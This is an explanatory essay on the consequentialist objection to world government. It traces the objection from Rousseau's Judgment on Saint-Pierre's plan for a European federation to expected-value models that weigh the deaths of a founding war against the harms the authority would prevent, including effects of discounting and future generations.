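# The consequentialist objection to world government: whether creating a global authority could do more harm than it prevents

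## What the objection claims and how it differs from other objections

World government would place all humankind under one political authority. Kings, popes and philosophers have proposed it since ancient times. Most modern advocates want it as a remedy for war, though some add poverty, pandemics and climate change. Critics usually reply that it could never come about, would turn into a tyranny, or is unnecessary. Someone can side with the advocates on all three points and still object that creating even a good world government may do more harm than it would prevent.

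Jean-Jacques Rousseau made this objection in 1756 about a federation of Europe rather than of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) calls it the consequentialist objection and states it generally: the evils that people would commit in creating a world government would outweigh its benefits. A shorter name is the transition objection. Transition harm is the harm done by the attempt to create the authority, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Including failed attempts is important because a war to unite the world that ends in stalemate may kill as many people as one that ends in union, without bringing any of the benefits.

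### World government, global governance and federation

A world government is a single political authority over all humankind, able to make binding decisions and enforce them on states. None has ever existed. The closest thing to one is probably the United Nations Security Council. The political philosopher W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz describes its powers in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* (Interpretation, 2018). Once the Council has found a threat to peace, it can impose economic sanctions or authorise military action, and it can ask member states for troops under special agreements. It still falls well short of a government, because the soldiers belong to the member states and the permanent members can block its decisions. Under the Charter, a decision on any matter other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, which are China, France,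 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, 2021).

Global governance is a wider term for the treaties, organisations and practices by which states manage common problems, with or without a world government. In the World Trade Organization, for example, states accept shared rules on trade but remain sovereign. Scholars disagree about where global governance ends and world government begins. B. S. Chimni, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards the network of international economic institutions as a "nascent global state" that serves powerful countries and transnational capital. If he is right, part of a world government already exists and was created without a world war.

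Many modern advocates of world government have in mind a federation, in which member states keep their own governments but submit some matters to a common authority that can enforce its decisions. The United States has been a federation since 1789. Before that it was a confederation, a looser union which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), typically lets members leave, gives them a veto on many issues and binds their governments but not their citizens directly. The American confederation's central government was too weak to enforce law, organise defence or secure trade between the states. The Constitution replaced it with a common government that acts on individual citizens.

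Even so, they differ over how much the members would have to give up. Richard Falk, a scholar of international relations who prefers global governance, thinks world government would require at least compulsory settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a theorist who thinks a world state is inevitable, believes it could leave national armies in place as long as it had a binding procedure for deciding on the collective use of force. This difference matters for transition harm because a state that would fight to keep its army might not fight over a voting procedure.

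### Judging by results

Consequentialism is the view that acts and policies are right or wrong because of their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a classic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain and thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people, not because of the promise itself. Many later consequentialists also count freedom, justice or knowledge. A consequentialist can therefore include lost liberty, as well as deaths, among the harms of a transition to world government. The classic version counts effects on everyone, present or future, so people whom a global authority would save a century from now matter as much as people who would die in founding it.

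The transition objection does not require anyone to accept consequentialism as a whole. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit refers to his earlier argument that it is hard to avoid being consequentialist about institutions, as distinct from the conduct that ethics addresses. That seems right at least in this case, because people want a world government mainly for what it would prevent.

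A related objection holds that killing innocent people is wrong even when it would save more lives. Philosophers often discuss a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy person and sharing out the organs. Most people find the operation abominable. Someone who applies that judgement to politics will reject a war to found a world government if it kills innocent people, however many others it would save. The transition objection, by contrast, claims that creating a world government would do more harm than it prevents, so anyone who raises it has to drop it if that claim turns out to be false.

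### Feasibility, desirability and necessity

The feasibility objection is that nobody could bring a world government about. Realists in international relations, who explain world politics by the struggle of states for power and survival, argue that states value their sovereignty too highly to surrender it. Korab-Karpowicz reports a different reason, which the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave in 1949: people obey laws because their community accepts them as roughly just, and governments cannot create such a community by signing a contract. Korab-Karpowicz concludes that no peaceful change to a world state is possible while religion, morality and wealth divide humanity as they do, and that a world state imposed by another world war would not last. The first of these claims is a feasibility objection for anyone who rules out war from the start, but it is the starting point of the transition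 objection for anyone who thinks a war might be worth fighting.

Others argue that a world government would be bad once it existed. The best-known version of this desirability objection is the tyranny objection, that it would be or become despotic. The political theorist Michael Walzer has a separate worry, that some cultures and religions can survive only if they stay partly separate from the rest of the world. Immanuel Kant feared that a world government would be weak as well as despotic, because he thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range.

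The necessity objection, that the world does not need a world government, goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people with no common power over them live in a war of every man against every man. Nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds, and the way out is for all of them to hand their power to a sovereign. Hobbes saw that sovereigns are in the same lawless condition towards one another, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He did not conclude that they need a sovereign above them, though his reasoning would seem to call for one. Kings who arm against each other, he wrote, "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a state. Because the state guards the frontier, a farmer does not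 have to spend all day guarding his own door and can expect to reap what he sows.

This remark still holds only to the extent that borders protect the people behind them. Wendt, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, argues that modern weapons leave states as exposed as individuals were in Hobbes's state of nature, in which case Hobbes's own reasoning starts to favour a common power. Korab-Karpowicz grants that military technology makes it useful to organise security globally, but he thinks the United Nations can do this if its members respect its rules. He also concedes that the main powers on the Security Council disagreed for most of the UN's history, which he attributes to differences between nations rather than to a failure of the institution. Whatever the cause, the Council often could not act, so people worried about nuclear war will want stronger protection than it has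 provided.

### A treaty that only a war could impose

An invented case helps distinguish the four objections. Suppose that a treaty would end all wars for a century. Its court is impartial, the treaty lets every people keep its laws and language, and no weaker agreement would have the same effect. Some governments refuse to sign. A coalition of the others would certainly win a war to force them to, but that war would kill 50 million people. Without the treaty, wars over the coming century would kill 20 million.

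Someone who accepts this description cannot object that the treaty is unattainable, since the coalition would win, or that it is oppressive or superfluous. She can still raise the transition objection, which is that the coalition should not go to war because the war would kill 30 million more people than the treaty would save.

Now suppose the wars that the treaty prevents would have been worse, killing 200 million people. On a simple count of lives, her objection would fail, while the feasibility, desirability and necessity objections would be just as weak as before. Conversely, if every government signed freely and the court then seized despotic power, the tyranny objection would apply in full even though the transition had caused no harm.

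Real proposals offer neither certain victory nor a perfect court, so the other objections have to be included in the same calculation. In the version where the treaty would save 200 million lives, the expected saving would fall to 40 million if the coalition had only one chance in five of winning. If the war would kill 50 million people whoever won, the expected saving would be smaller than the death toll, and the transition objection would apply again. The expected benefit would be lower still if the court tended to oppress people, or if existing bodies would prevent some wars anyway, because preventing those wars would not count as a benefit of the treaty.

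### The argument in four premises

In steps, the argument is:

1. Only force or upheaval can establish a global authority.
2. That upheaval would do great harm.
3. The harm may exceed the harm that the authority would prevent.
4. We should not create institutions whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit.

The premises do not strictly entail the natural conclusion, that we should not create a global authority, because premise 3 is about what may happen and premise 4 is about expected harm. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a war that kills 500 million people amounts to 50 million expected deaths, but an authority might prevent more deaths than that.

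A critic can close the gap in two ways. She can strengthen premise 3 and claim that the expected harm of the transition is greater than the expected benefit, which commits her to estimates she may have no good way of making. Or she can settle for the weaker conclusion that nobody should set out to create a global authority without good reason to think it would do more good than harm. This second version is easier to defend and closer to Rousseau, who wrote only that a federation would "perhaps" do more harm than it prevented. Its weak point is that it places the burden of proof only on advocates of world government. Leaving the world as it is also carries risks, and those advocates can fairly ask why defenders of the present system should not have to justify keeping it.

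Premise 4 includes the word "expected" because founders must choose before they know how things will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some consequentialists say that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others judge her by the results she could reasonably have foreseen and conclude that she did nothing wrong. By this second standard, the founders of an authority would not have acted wrongly just because it led to a disaster they could not have foreseen, but they would have acted wrongly if they fought a reckless war that happened to turn out well.

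Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how politics works, and either could be false while the other is true. If the holdouts in the invented case gave in to a threat before any fighting began, premise 1 would be true of the treaty and premise 2 would be false. Premise 1 is easier to refute because it contains the word "only", so a single peaceful route would refute it. Kant at one point imagined an international state that would keep growing until it included all the peoples of the earth, and such a state might not need a founding war.

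The philosopher Kai Nielsen argued that by the time governments are willing to cede enough power to create a good world government, they will already be cooperating so well that they no longer need one. Wendt answers that even a cooperative world needs a way to enforce its rules against outlaw states and groups. If Nielsen is closer to the truth, a world government can be created peacefully mainly when there is little harm left for it to prevent. While the danger is still great, the choice is between a forced union and no union.

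## Rousseau's argument about a federation of Europe

Rousseau was writing about a plan by Charles Castel, Abbé de Saint-Pierre (1658–1743), a French clergyman who published a project for perpetual peace in Europe in 1713, the year of the Peace of Utrecht, and kept producing new versions of it. Rousseau met him at Mme Dupin's salon shortly before the abbé died. Spector (2009), in *The Plan for Perpetual Peace*, describes how Mme Dupin later wanted a tribute to him, and how Rousseau left Paris in 1756 with seventeen volumes of the abbé's printed works and five boxes of manuscripts to turn into something people might read.

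Rousseau wrote two texts about the abbé de Saint-Pierre's peace plan. The Abstract makes the best case for it, often with arguments of Rousseau's own, and the Judgment contains his criticisms. He wrote them at the same time but kept them separate because he thought it would be useless to let the abbé's "visions" pass, and dishonourable to refute them rigorously in a work that was supposed to do the abbé credit. The Abstract came out in 1761 and was soon reprinted. The Judgment, which raises the transition objection in its last lines, came out only in 1782, four years after Rousseau's death. In the meantime readers assumed that he agreed with Saint-Pierre, and Voltaire publicly mocked him for it. According to Institut Rousseau's *Comment faire la paix* (2025), his decision to hold back the Judgment caused a deep misunderstanding of his position.

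### Saint-Pierre's plan as Rousseau abridged it

In *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* (C. E. Vaughan's 1917 translation), Rousseau begins the case for a European federation with the claim that people live under law with their fellow citizens but in a state of nature with everyone else. By forming states, he argues, people ended private wars but started national wars "a thousand times more terrible". Treaties between rulers are only truces, because only the signatories guarantee them and nobody has ever settled what each ruler is entitled to. Even rulers who wanted to be just would end up fighting, since no common rule decides between their claims.

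The remedy is a treaty of five articles:

1. The sovereigns form a perpetual and irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress, the Diet, that settles all their disputes by arbitration or judgment.
2. The treaty fixes who votes in the Diet, how the presidency rotates and what each member pays.
3. Each member keeps the territory it holds on the day of signing, with its existing rules of succession, and gives up all older claims.
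4. If a member defies the Diet, prepares for war or makes a hostile treaty, all the others attack it at common expense until it disarms, obeys and pays the costs.
5. The Diet makes further rules by a bare majority at first and by three-quarters after five years, but only a unanimous vote can change the five articles.

Rousseau lists nineteen voting members, from the Emperor and the kings of France, Spain and England to groups of small states that share a vote. He leaves out Turkey. This is a federation in the full sense, though only of Europe, because no member can leave and all must obey the Diet. No prince could hope to gain from a war against all the others, and none would need to attack first out of fear. Rousseau reckons they could also save more than half of their ordinary military spending, even after paying for a federal army.

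The third article has a drawback however the federation comes about, because it protects each ruler against his own subjects as well as against his neighbours. An unsigned essay, Classics of Strategy's *“Abstract” and “Judgment” of Saint-Pierre’s Project for Perpetual Peace in Europe*, points out that such a federation would in practice be a powerful force against revolution and republican government. Leibniz had already noticed that subjects would have no right to bring complaints against their sovereign. According to Spector, Saint-Pierre replied that tyranny would be no harsher under a system of peace than under a system of war. Anyone who values liberty will therefore judge the federation somewhat less beneficial than the number of lives it saves would suggest.

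### Why the princes would refuse

Rousseau opens the Judgment by conceding that the plan's usefulness to every prince and people is as well proved as any moral truth. He writes that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last forever, because everyone would learn from experience that they benefited from it. But the princes who would defend the federation once it existed would resist its creation just as strongly. Saint-Pierre's book therefore seems useless for founding the federation and unnecessary for preserving it.

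Rousseau explains why princes would resist a federation by distinguishing their real interest from their apparent interest. A prince's real interest is lasting peace, but his apparent interest is absolute independence, which frees him from law and leaves him at the mercy of luck. Rousseau compares him to a pilot who would rather show off among the rocks in a storm than lie safely at anchor.

On Rousseau's account, kings care only about extending their rule abroad and making it more absolute at home. The Diet would stop them from expanding by fixing the frontiers. It would also hinder absolute rule, because it could not protect princes from rebellion for long without protecting their subjects from tyranny. The two ambitions also reinforce each other, since an oppressed people supplies the money and men for conquest, and war gives kings an excuse to take more of both.

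Rousseau adds two reasons why the gains from peace would not win princes over. A prince who goes to war knows the risk, but he trusts his own cleverness more than he fears bad luck. And the benefits of peace would go to all states alike, so they would not help a ruler who wants to be stronger than his neighbours. The prospect of saving money would not change his mind, because he wants money and power each as a means to the other.

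Saint-Pierre had told princes that their true glory lay in the happiness of their subjects. In the Abstract, Rousseau wrote that he "would not dare" to give that answer. When the censor wanted him to say that he would dare, Rousseau suggested leaving his own words in the text and putting the censor's in the list of errata.

The princes may not be mistaken about their interests, though the word "apparent" implies that they are. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau says that kings know perfectly well that a flourishing people does not serve their personal interest, which is to have subjects too weak to resist them. Spector concludes that a despot always has an interest in waging war to keep himself in power. This matters for the claim that only force could create the federation. A mistaken prince might sign freely if a ruinous war or a good argument changed his mind, but one who would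 lose his power under the treaty will sign only if someone makes him.

In Rousseau's account, ministers correctly see that war serves their interests. They need it to make themselves indispensable, to find posts for their followers, and to set up monopolies and oppress the people in the name of necessity. Even a king who saw the advantages of peace would be advised by ministers who stood to lose by it.

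Rousseau argues that even if every prince and minister meant well, they would all have to see at the same moment that the common good offered each of them more than he could get alone. He thinks it hopeless to expect this. Without it, only force could create the federation: "one must not write books, but raise armies", in the translation in Open Book Publishers' *The European Union*.

This last step is weaker than the rest. It shows that all the powers are unlikely to agree at once, but a federation could start with a few willing members and admit others later. Saint-Pierre himself thought the best time to start one would be just after a major war, when rulers had fresh reasons to want peace. Rousseau would presumably answer that a partial league is just another alliance, since he insists that a real federation must include all the important powers.

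### Henry IV's design

Rousseau illustrates what force would involve with the example of Henry IV of France, who reigned from 1589 to 1610, and his minister Sully. Saint-Pierre had claimed that his plan originated with them. In Rousseau's telling, Henry meant to found a "Christian Commonwealth" by first breaking the power of the Habsburgs, the family that ruled Spain and held the imperial throne in Germany. The main source for this story is Sully's own memoirs, and historians have since doubted that Henry had any such plan. The story is therefore better evidence of what Rousseau thought founding a federation would take than of what Henry nearly did.

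Henry won over his allies one at a time, and none of them joined for perpetual peace. The king of England wanted to be rid of Spanish-backed conspiracies, and the king of Sweden wanted Pomerania. The Duke of Savoy was to get Milan and a crown, the Pope was to get Naples, and the Dutch would be sure of their freedom. Only Sully knew the whole design, and the allies helped carry it out without knowing its purpose.

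Henry spent fifteen years of peace preparing for a war that was supposed to end all wars. He filled his treasury and arsenals and governed well enough that he could leave the kingdom without fear of disorder. He could deploy 60,000 men and twenty warships and fight for six years without new taxes. France and England were to keep none of the conquests, which calmed any suspicion of Henry's motives. But Rousseau saw that Henry did not need any land, because dividing up the possessions of the only ruler stronger than himself would make him the most powerful man in Europe. An assassin killed Henry before the war started.

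Rousseau admires all this and thinks the plan had everything that could promise success. But his own Abstract gives reasons for doubt. In it he argues that no prince or league of princes could permanently change the order of Europe by force, because the other powers would unite against them and the victors would quarrel among themselves. He doubts that even two powers have ever joined in a conquest without disputing the troops each supplied or the division of the spoils. Henry's league was much larger and was held together mostly by the promise of spoils. If Rousseau's general rule is sound, the most likely outcome was a long war that produced no federation.

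He could reply that Henry was an exception, a great captain facing an enemy in decline. That would save the example but make the founding of a federation depend on a very rare combination of circumstances. Rousseau himself sets a demanding standard for such undertakings. He says that people forced into a risky venture may have to leave something to chance. But if nothing forces them to act and only success could justify what they do, they should not begin unless success is certain.

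### "Perhaps"

Near the end of the Judgment, Rousseau says that lasting peace is a ridiculous project under present conditions, but that it would become reasonable again with another Henry and another Sully. He then corrects himself and says that we should console ourselves for its failure, because only violent means could have carried it out. "No Federation could ever be established", he writes, "except by a revolution." He asks who would dare to say whether Europe should want such a league or fear it. The league could "perhaps do more harm in a moment than it would guard against for ages".

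Rousseau probably uses "revolution" to mean any violent overturning of the European order, rather than a popular uprising specifically. A little earlier, he used the same word for the war that Henry was about to launch.

Vaughan's translation is close to a newer one by Christopher Kelly and Judith Bush, which Spector quotes. They have "all at once" where he has "in a moment", and "for centuries" where he has "for ages", but both translations keep the word "perhaps". In both, Rousseau is sure that a federation needs a revolution. He does not estimate how many deaths a founding war would cause or how many peace would prevent, and claims only that nobody can confidently say which number would be greater.

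Rousseau's argument is enough to trouble someone about to start a war to create the federation, but it has much less force against someone who proposes another congress, because a failed congress would do little harm.

### A federation that would last for ever

Rousseau's ending is hard to reconcile with his opening. If a federation that existed for one day really would last for ever, it would go on preventing wars without end, and only an enormous harm could outweigh that. The comparison depends on how long the authority lasts, but Rousseau did not work it out, and he went from "for ever" in the opening to "for ages" in the last line.

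Rousseau expects the federation to last because its members would learn that each of them gains by it, and this reason suggests one way to reconcile the two passages. His expectation is plausible if all the members start out secure in what they own. But a federation created by defeating the Habsburgs would include states that had just lost Milan or Naples, and whose main experience at the start would be defeat. His prediction may therefore hold only for a federation founded by consent, which he has ruled out.

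Vaughan, writing during the First World War, doubted that a federation would last even if its members joined willingly. Its army would consist of the members' own subjects, and he saw "no chance whatever" that British, German or Russian soldiers would fight their own countrymen on its orders. If he was right, the federation's benefits might last years instead of centuries, and the harm from a much smaller war to create it would outweigh them.

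Rousseau also thought that without a federation, Europe's wars would continue but not get worse. In the Abstract he compares them to waves that keep disturbing the sea without changing its level. They are frequent and cruel, but no state is strong enough to destroy the others, and he even says that Europe's troubles cannot increase. If the harm of ordinary wars is limited, it is easier to imagine that one great war to found a federation could do more harm than the wars it was meant to end. Vaughan, however, thought that wars had become far deadlier since Rousseau's time, and concluded that a federation was harder to achieve than before and "a thousand times more necessary".

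Battle deaths alone would not measure the harm of a war to found a federation. Rousseau says that most of a war's loss of life happens away from the battlefield, and he counts the children who are never born, the interrupted trade and the abandoned fields. He was arguing against conquest in general, but a founding war would cause the same losses.

### Harm or a limit on means

In Vaughan's translation, Rousseau says the plan needed "violent means from which humanity must needs shrink". This sounds like a moral limit, and if Rousseau meant it as one, he could have rejected the plan without comparing harms.

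The essay from Classics of Strategy quotes the newer translation, in which the means are "violent and formidable to humanity". "Humanity" could simply mean the human race, which has reason to fear the harm such means would do to it. On this reading, the phrase leads directly to the comparison of harms in the last sentence.

The rest of the Judgment favours the second reading. Rousseau calls Henry's project "beyond praise" and says that it would be reasonable again if Henry and Sully came back, though he knows that it involved a war of conquest. The essay notes that he never criticises Henry for deceiving his allies. Someone who thought such means wrong whatever their results could hardly have written this way. Rousseau seems to worry that without a leader of Henry's ability, the violence would be just as great and the peace much less likely. Still, his talk of consolation suggests some relief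 that nobody will have to use these means, which weighing consequences alone does not quite explain.

### What the ending is about

In his introduction, Vaughan writes that the Judgment turns "solely upon the question whether the scheme is ever likely to be adopted". He is right about most of the text, since Rousseau spends nearly all of it explaining why princes and ministers will reject the scheme and how Henry hoped to overcome their opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy isolates the last lines and presents them as the consequentialist objection.

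"Solely" goes too far, because whether the league is to be desired or feared is a separate question from whether anyone will adopt it. But the two are closely connected, because Rousseau first argues that princes will not agree, which leaves force, and only then asks what harm force would do. If he is wrong about the princes, the worry about harm has no basis. He also offers that worry as a consolation to the plan's admirers, after explaining why it failed, which may be why he wrote only "perhaps".

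Spector finds the conclusion ambiguous. She thinks Rousseau doubts that the federation can be founded while absolute monarchs rule Europe. On her reading, it might be possible with a negotiator as skilful as Henry, or if the states were no longer despotic. In the closing lines, Rousseau warns of what might happen if someone tries to impose the federation without either condition.

Classics of Strategy suggests that Rousseau wrote for two kinds of reader. Good-hearted admirers of Saint-Pierre would learn to expect little from politics, while a rare statesman who was both ambitious and wise could study how Henry pursued his plan. Rousseau's long and admiring account of Henry's preparations fits this reading. But his closing question applies to such a statesman too, who would have to answer it before going to war.

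### Well-governed states

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rousseau's answer to war was to reform states from within. He held that states make war, and that individuals take part only as members of a state. He thought that if states were governed as he recommends in *The Social Contract*, they would have no cause to fight and no need for a world government. Kant later combined the reform of states with a looser federation.

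Some scholars connect this idea with the Judgment. Spector cites Sven Stelling-Michaud, who edited Rousseau's political writings and thinks Rousseau wanted to federate sovereign peoples instead of monarchs. Giuseppe Roggerone argues that the states would have to become republics first, leaving Rousseau to choose between utopia and revolution. Spector disagrees. She finds no passage in which Rousseau proposes turning the large European states into republics, and she quotes a fragment in which he calls their abuses "impossible to correct" because the people who could end them profit from them.

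In the same fragment he says that the ties between the powers would never leave any of them the time and security to remake its constitution. The alternative therefore faces much the same difficulty as the federation, because states would have to reform before there could be peace but would need peace in order to reform. Force would not easily solve this problem either. Rousseau knew that the Dutch and the Swiss had won their freedom by driving out tyrants, but he thought revolution dangerous and ruled it out for peoples corrupted by long servitude. Revolutions in one country after another could also do a great deal of transition harm.

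Good government at home might not bring peace. In his *Discourse on Political Economy*, Rousseau says that a state's general will can be just towards its own citizens but unjust towards foreigners. In *Émile* (1762), he considers a more modest plan, in which states form leagues that help them resist unjust attack but leave each one sovereign. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann thinks that such a league would only let small states act wisely while others act foolishly.

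According to Vaughan, someone told Rousseau late in his life that he would never persuade kings to accept lasting peace. Rousseau replied that kings would be forced to accept it one day, when their subjects got tired of shedding blood for them. He admitted that nations might still fight, but he hoped they would do so much less often, because they would fight only for real and large interests. Vaughan repeated the story during a war in which, he thought, whole nations had caught the madness that people once attributed only to kings.

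## How the harm of a transition is weighed against the harm it prevents

Rousseau left his comparison of harms without numbers, but four quantities are enough for a rough one. H is the harm of the attempt to create the authority, and q is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it succeeds, the authority prevents an amount of harm b each year and lasts for L years. The harm that the attempt prevents on average is then q × b × L. If later harms count as much as present ones, the attempt pays only if

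q × b × L > H

The break-even time is the value of L that makes the two sides equal, which is H divided by q × b.

Suppose, for illustration, that a war to unite the world would kill 50 million people and have a one in four chance of succeeding. If it succeeded, the new authority would prevent wars that otherwise kill 500,000 people a year. On average, the attempt would save 125,000 lives a year, so the authority would have to last 400 years to make up for the deaths. If success were certain, it would have to last 100 years. The American federation has lasted more than 100 years but less than 400.

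If people kept trying to create a world authority until they succeeded, they would fight four wars on average and lose 200 million lives. The authority would then need 400 years to save as many. The first 100 years would make up for the war that founded it, and the other 300 for the failed attempts.

The chance of failure also affects H. A quick victory might kill 20 million people, while a defeat or a stalemate kills 60 million. With one chance in four of victory, the average is 50 million, as before. If the coalition were sure to win, the war would kill only 20 million, and the break-even time would be 40 years instead of 100. Estimating H therefore requires estimating q. A failed attempt might also leave the survivors less willing to cooperate, and H should include any later wars that result.

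In *Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance*, Miklós and Tanyi argue that individuals probably have no duty to fight for a world government today, because any one person's effort would almost certainly be wasted and its expected benefit is therefore too small to create an obligation. This is convincing for a lone campaigner, but much less so for an alliance of great powers, whose chance of success might be substantial and whose failure would do far more harm than wasted effort.

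### When the danger is extinction

An authority might also make human extinction less likely. Suppose it cut the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 8 million expected deaths a year, sixteen times as many as in the example of ordinary wars. If the founding war still killed 50 million people and had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the break-even time would fall from 400 years to 25.

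Cutting the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points would be a large reduction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six, a figure that Jebari and Adler (2025) use in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* to illustrate the stakes. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.18% a year, so the authority would have to remove more than half of the risk.

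Preventing nuclear war alone would not achieve this. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only about 0.1%. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, eliminating that 0.1% risk would save only about 80,000 lives a year on average, and breaking even would take 2,500 years.

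A nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale one would kill at least 5 billion, mostly through famine, though they note that some researchers doubt that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate so severely. On their assumption, an authority that removed Ord's 5% risk would save 2.5 million lives a year on average and break even after 80 years. Most of the benefit of abolishing nuclear war therefore comes from preventing wars that humanity would survive.

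### What would happen anyway

The harm prevented each year is the harm that would occur if no one tried to create the authority, minus the harm that would occur with it. The first amount is the baseline, and advocates and critics can reach opposite conclusions just by choosing different baselines.

In *Material interests, class compromise and socialism* (1980), the political scientist Adam Przeworski asked whether workers would be better off under socialism. He thought it wrong to compare capitalism's historical record with socialism's potential, because capitalism could also improve. It is similarly unfair to compare an ideal world court with the actual record of the United Nations. The court should be compared with what states could achieve by other means over the same period. If better treaties would prevent 300,000 of the 500,000 yearly deaths in the example, the authority would prevent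 only the remaining 200,000, and its break-even time would rise from 400 years to 1,000.

Some of these other means are cheap and do not require a war. Shulman and Thornley list measures that the United States could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and project that they would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think the measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. By their cautious estimate, this reduction would be worth $646 billion to Americans, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

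If states took cheap measures first, a world government would also have less risk left to remove. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a pandemic risk with two stages, each with a 10% probability, so that the total risk is 1%. One measure halves the probability of the first stage, and another halves that of the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but if both are taken, the later one removes only a quarter of a point.

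The baseline can also get worse, as Vaughan thought it had since Rousseau's time. If the yearly harm an authority could prevent doubles, its break-even time halves.

The world may also unite without any special attempt. Jebari and Adler argue from several theories of international relations that a world system of governance will probably emerge within a few centuries. They define this as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with accepted authority and helps states cooperate. It could be anything from a close union of sovereign states to a world state. They report Wendt's guess that a world state will emerge in about 200 years. If he is right, a war to found one now would only bring it forward by 200 years, and only the good it did in those years would count as a benefit of the war. If the world state needed 400 years to prevent as much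 harm as the war caused, the war would do more harm than good even if the state lasted for ever.

### Discounting

Governments usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At an annual discount rate of r, they divide a harm t years away by (1 + r)^t. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency has used rates of 2% and 3%, and that the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use 3% and 7%. A death a hundred years from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as a death today at 3%, and less than an eight-hundredth as much at 7%.

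With discounting, even an authority that lasts forever has a finite value, because its discounted yearly benefits shrink towards zero. They add up to q × b / r. In the example of ordinary wars, a discount rate of 2% gives a total of 6.25 million deaths prevented, far fewer than the 50 million that the founding war would cause. The table shows the break-even times for a war that kills 50 million people and has a one in four chance of succeeding.

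| Discount rate | Authority prevents 500,000 deaths a year | Authority prevents 8 million expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 years | 25 years |
| 2% | never | 35 years |
| 3% | never | 47 years |
| 7% | never | never |

If the harm to be prevented is ordinary war, any discount rate above 0.25% is enough to rule out trying to create a global authority. Discounting also makes it matter much less whether the authority lasts for centuries. At a rate of 3%, about 95% of the value of an everlasting authority comes from its first hundred years.

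Shulman and Thornley give the usual reasons for discounting future benefits, which are that money has other uses and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Neither reason applies easily to a founding war. Nobody can invest the lives lost in a war to save more lives later, as they might with money. A classic utilitarian will not accept impatience as a reason to let more people die in the future.

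A better reason to give later benefits less weight is that the authority may have collapsed by then. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last about 100 years on average, and the effect on the total would be almost the same as discounting at 1%. But if L is already the average lifetime, discounting for collapse as well would count the same risk twice.

### Who bears the cost

A total of 50 million deaths does not show who would die. If the risk fell equally on all 8 billion people, each person would have about a 0.6% chance of dying in the founding war. In the extinction example, the attempt would also lower each person's yearly risk of death by 0.025 percentage points on average, allowing for its 75% chance of failure. Anyone who would otherwise live more than 25 years would gain overall, so a young person might reasonably favour the attempt and a very old person might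 reasonably oppose it.

Deaths in a war fall unevenly across populations. If all 50 million deaths occurred in a region of 500 million people, everyone there would have a one in ten chance of being killed. At the same yearly benefit, they would have to live another 400 years to come out ahead, while people elsewhere would get the same protection at no risk. The totals would be unchanged, but people in the war zone would have a strong reason to resist, which could make the war longer and less likely to succeed. Consequentialists who value fairness as well as lives would also count the unequal burden as a harm.

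### Whether future generations count

The figure of 8 million expected deaths a year includes only people alive when extinction occurs. In a guest post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. After the first, the survivors could probably rebuild civilisation. If future people count, the second war is much worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

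Including future lives changes the result greatly. Suppose that 8 billion people would be born in each of the next hundred centuries. Extinction would then prevent 800 billion future lives as well as ending the 8 billion present ones, and the break-even time in the extinction example would fall from 25 years to three months. Jebari and Adler cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies could contain 10²³ human beings. With that many lives at stake, a war that killed 50 million people would save as many lives as it took, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in two quadrillion.

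Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on reasoning like this. They are discussing longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, and the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Governments that acted on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They might pay scientists to give up even slightly dangerous research, or build colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the rest of the world. To pay for this, they would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Most people care only to a limited degree whether future generations exist, so a government that demanded these sacrifices would lose their support.

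Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should instead spend what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, plus whatever they are willing to give for the sake of the far future. They think an average gift of $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough to build extensive refuges where people could survive a catastrophe. They expect this policy to reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a policy of extreme sacrifice would, because most of the best measures already benefit people alive today.

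A war to found a world government would require far greater sacrifices than higher taxes. If Shulman and Thornley are right about voters, a democracy could not keep up a war fought mainly for people who do not yet exist, and a war that loses public support halfway is likely to fail. Their argument has less force if voters believe the war would protect them and their children. It does not show that counting future generations is a mistake, and public reluctance would not stop a dictatorship from fighting such a war.

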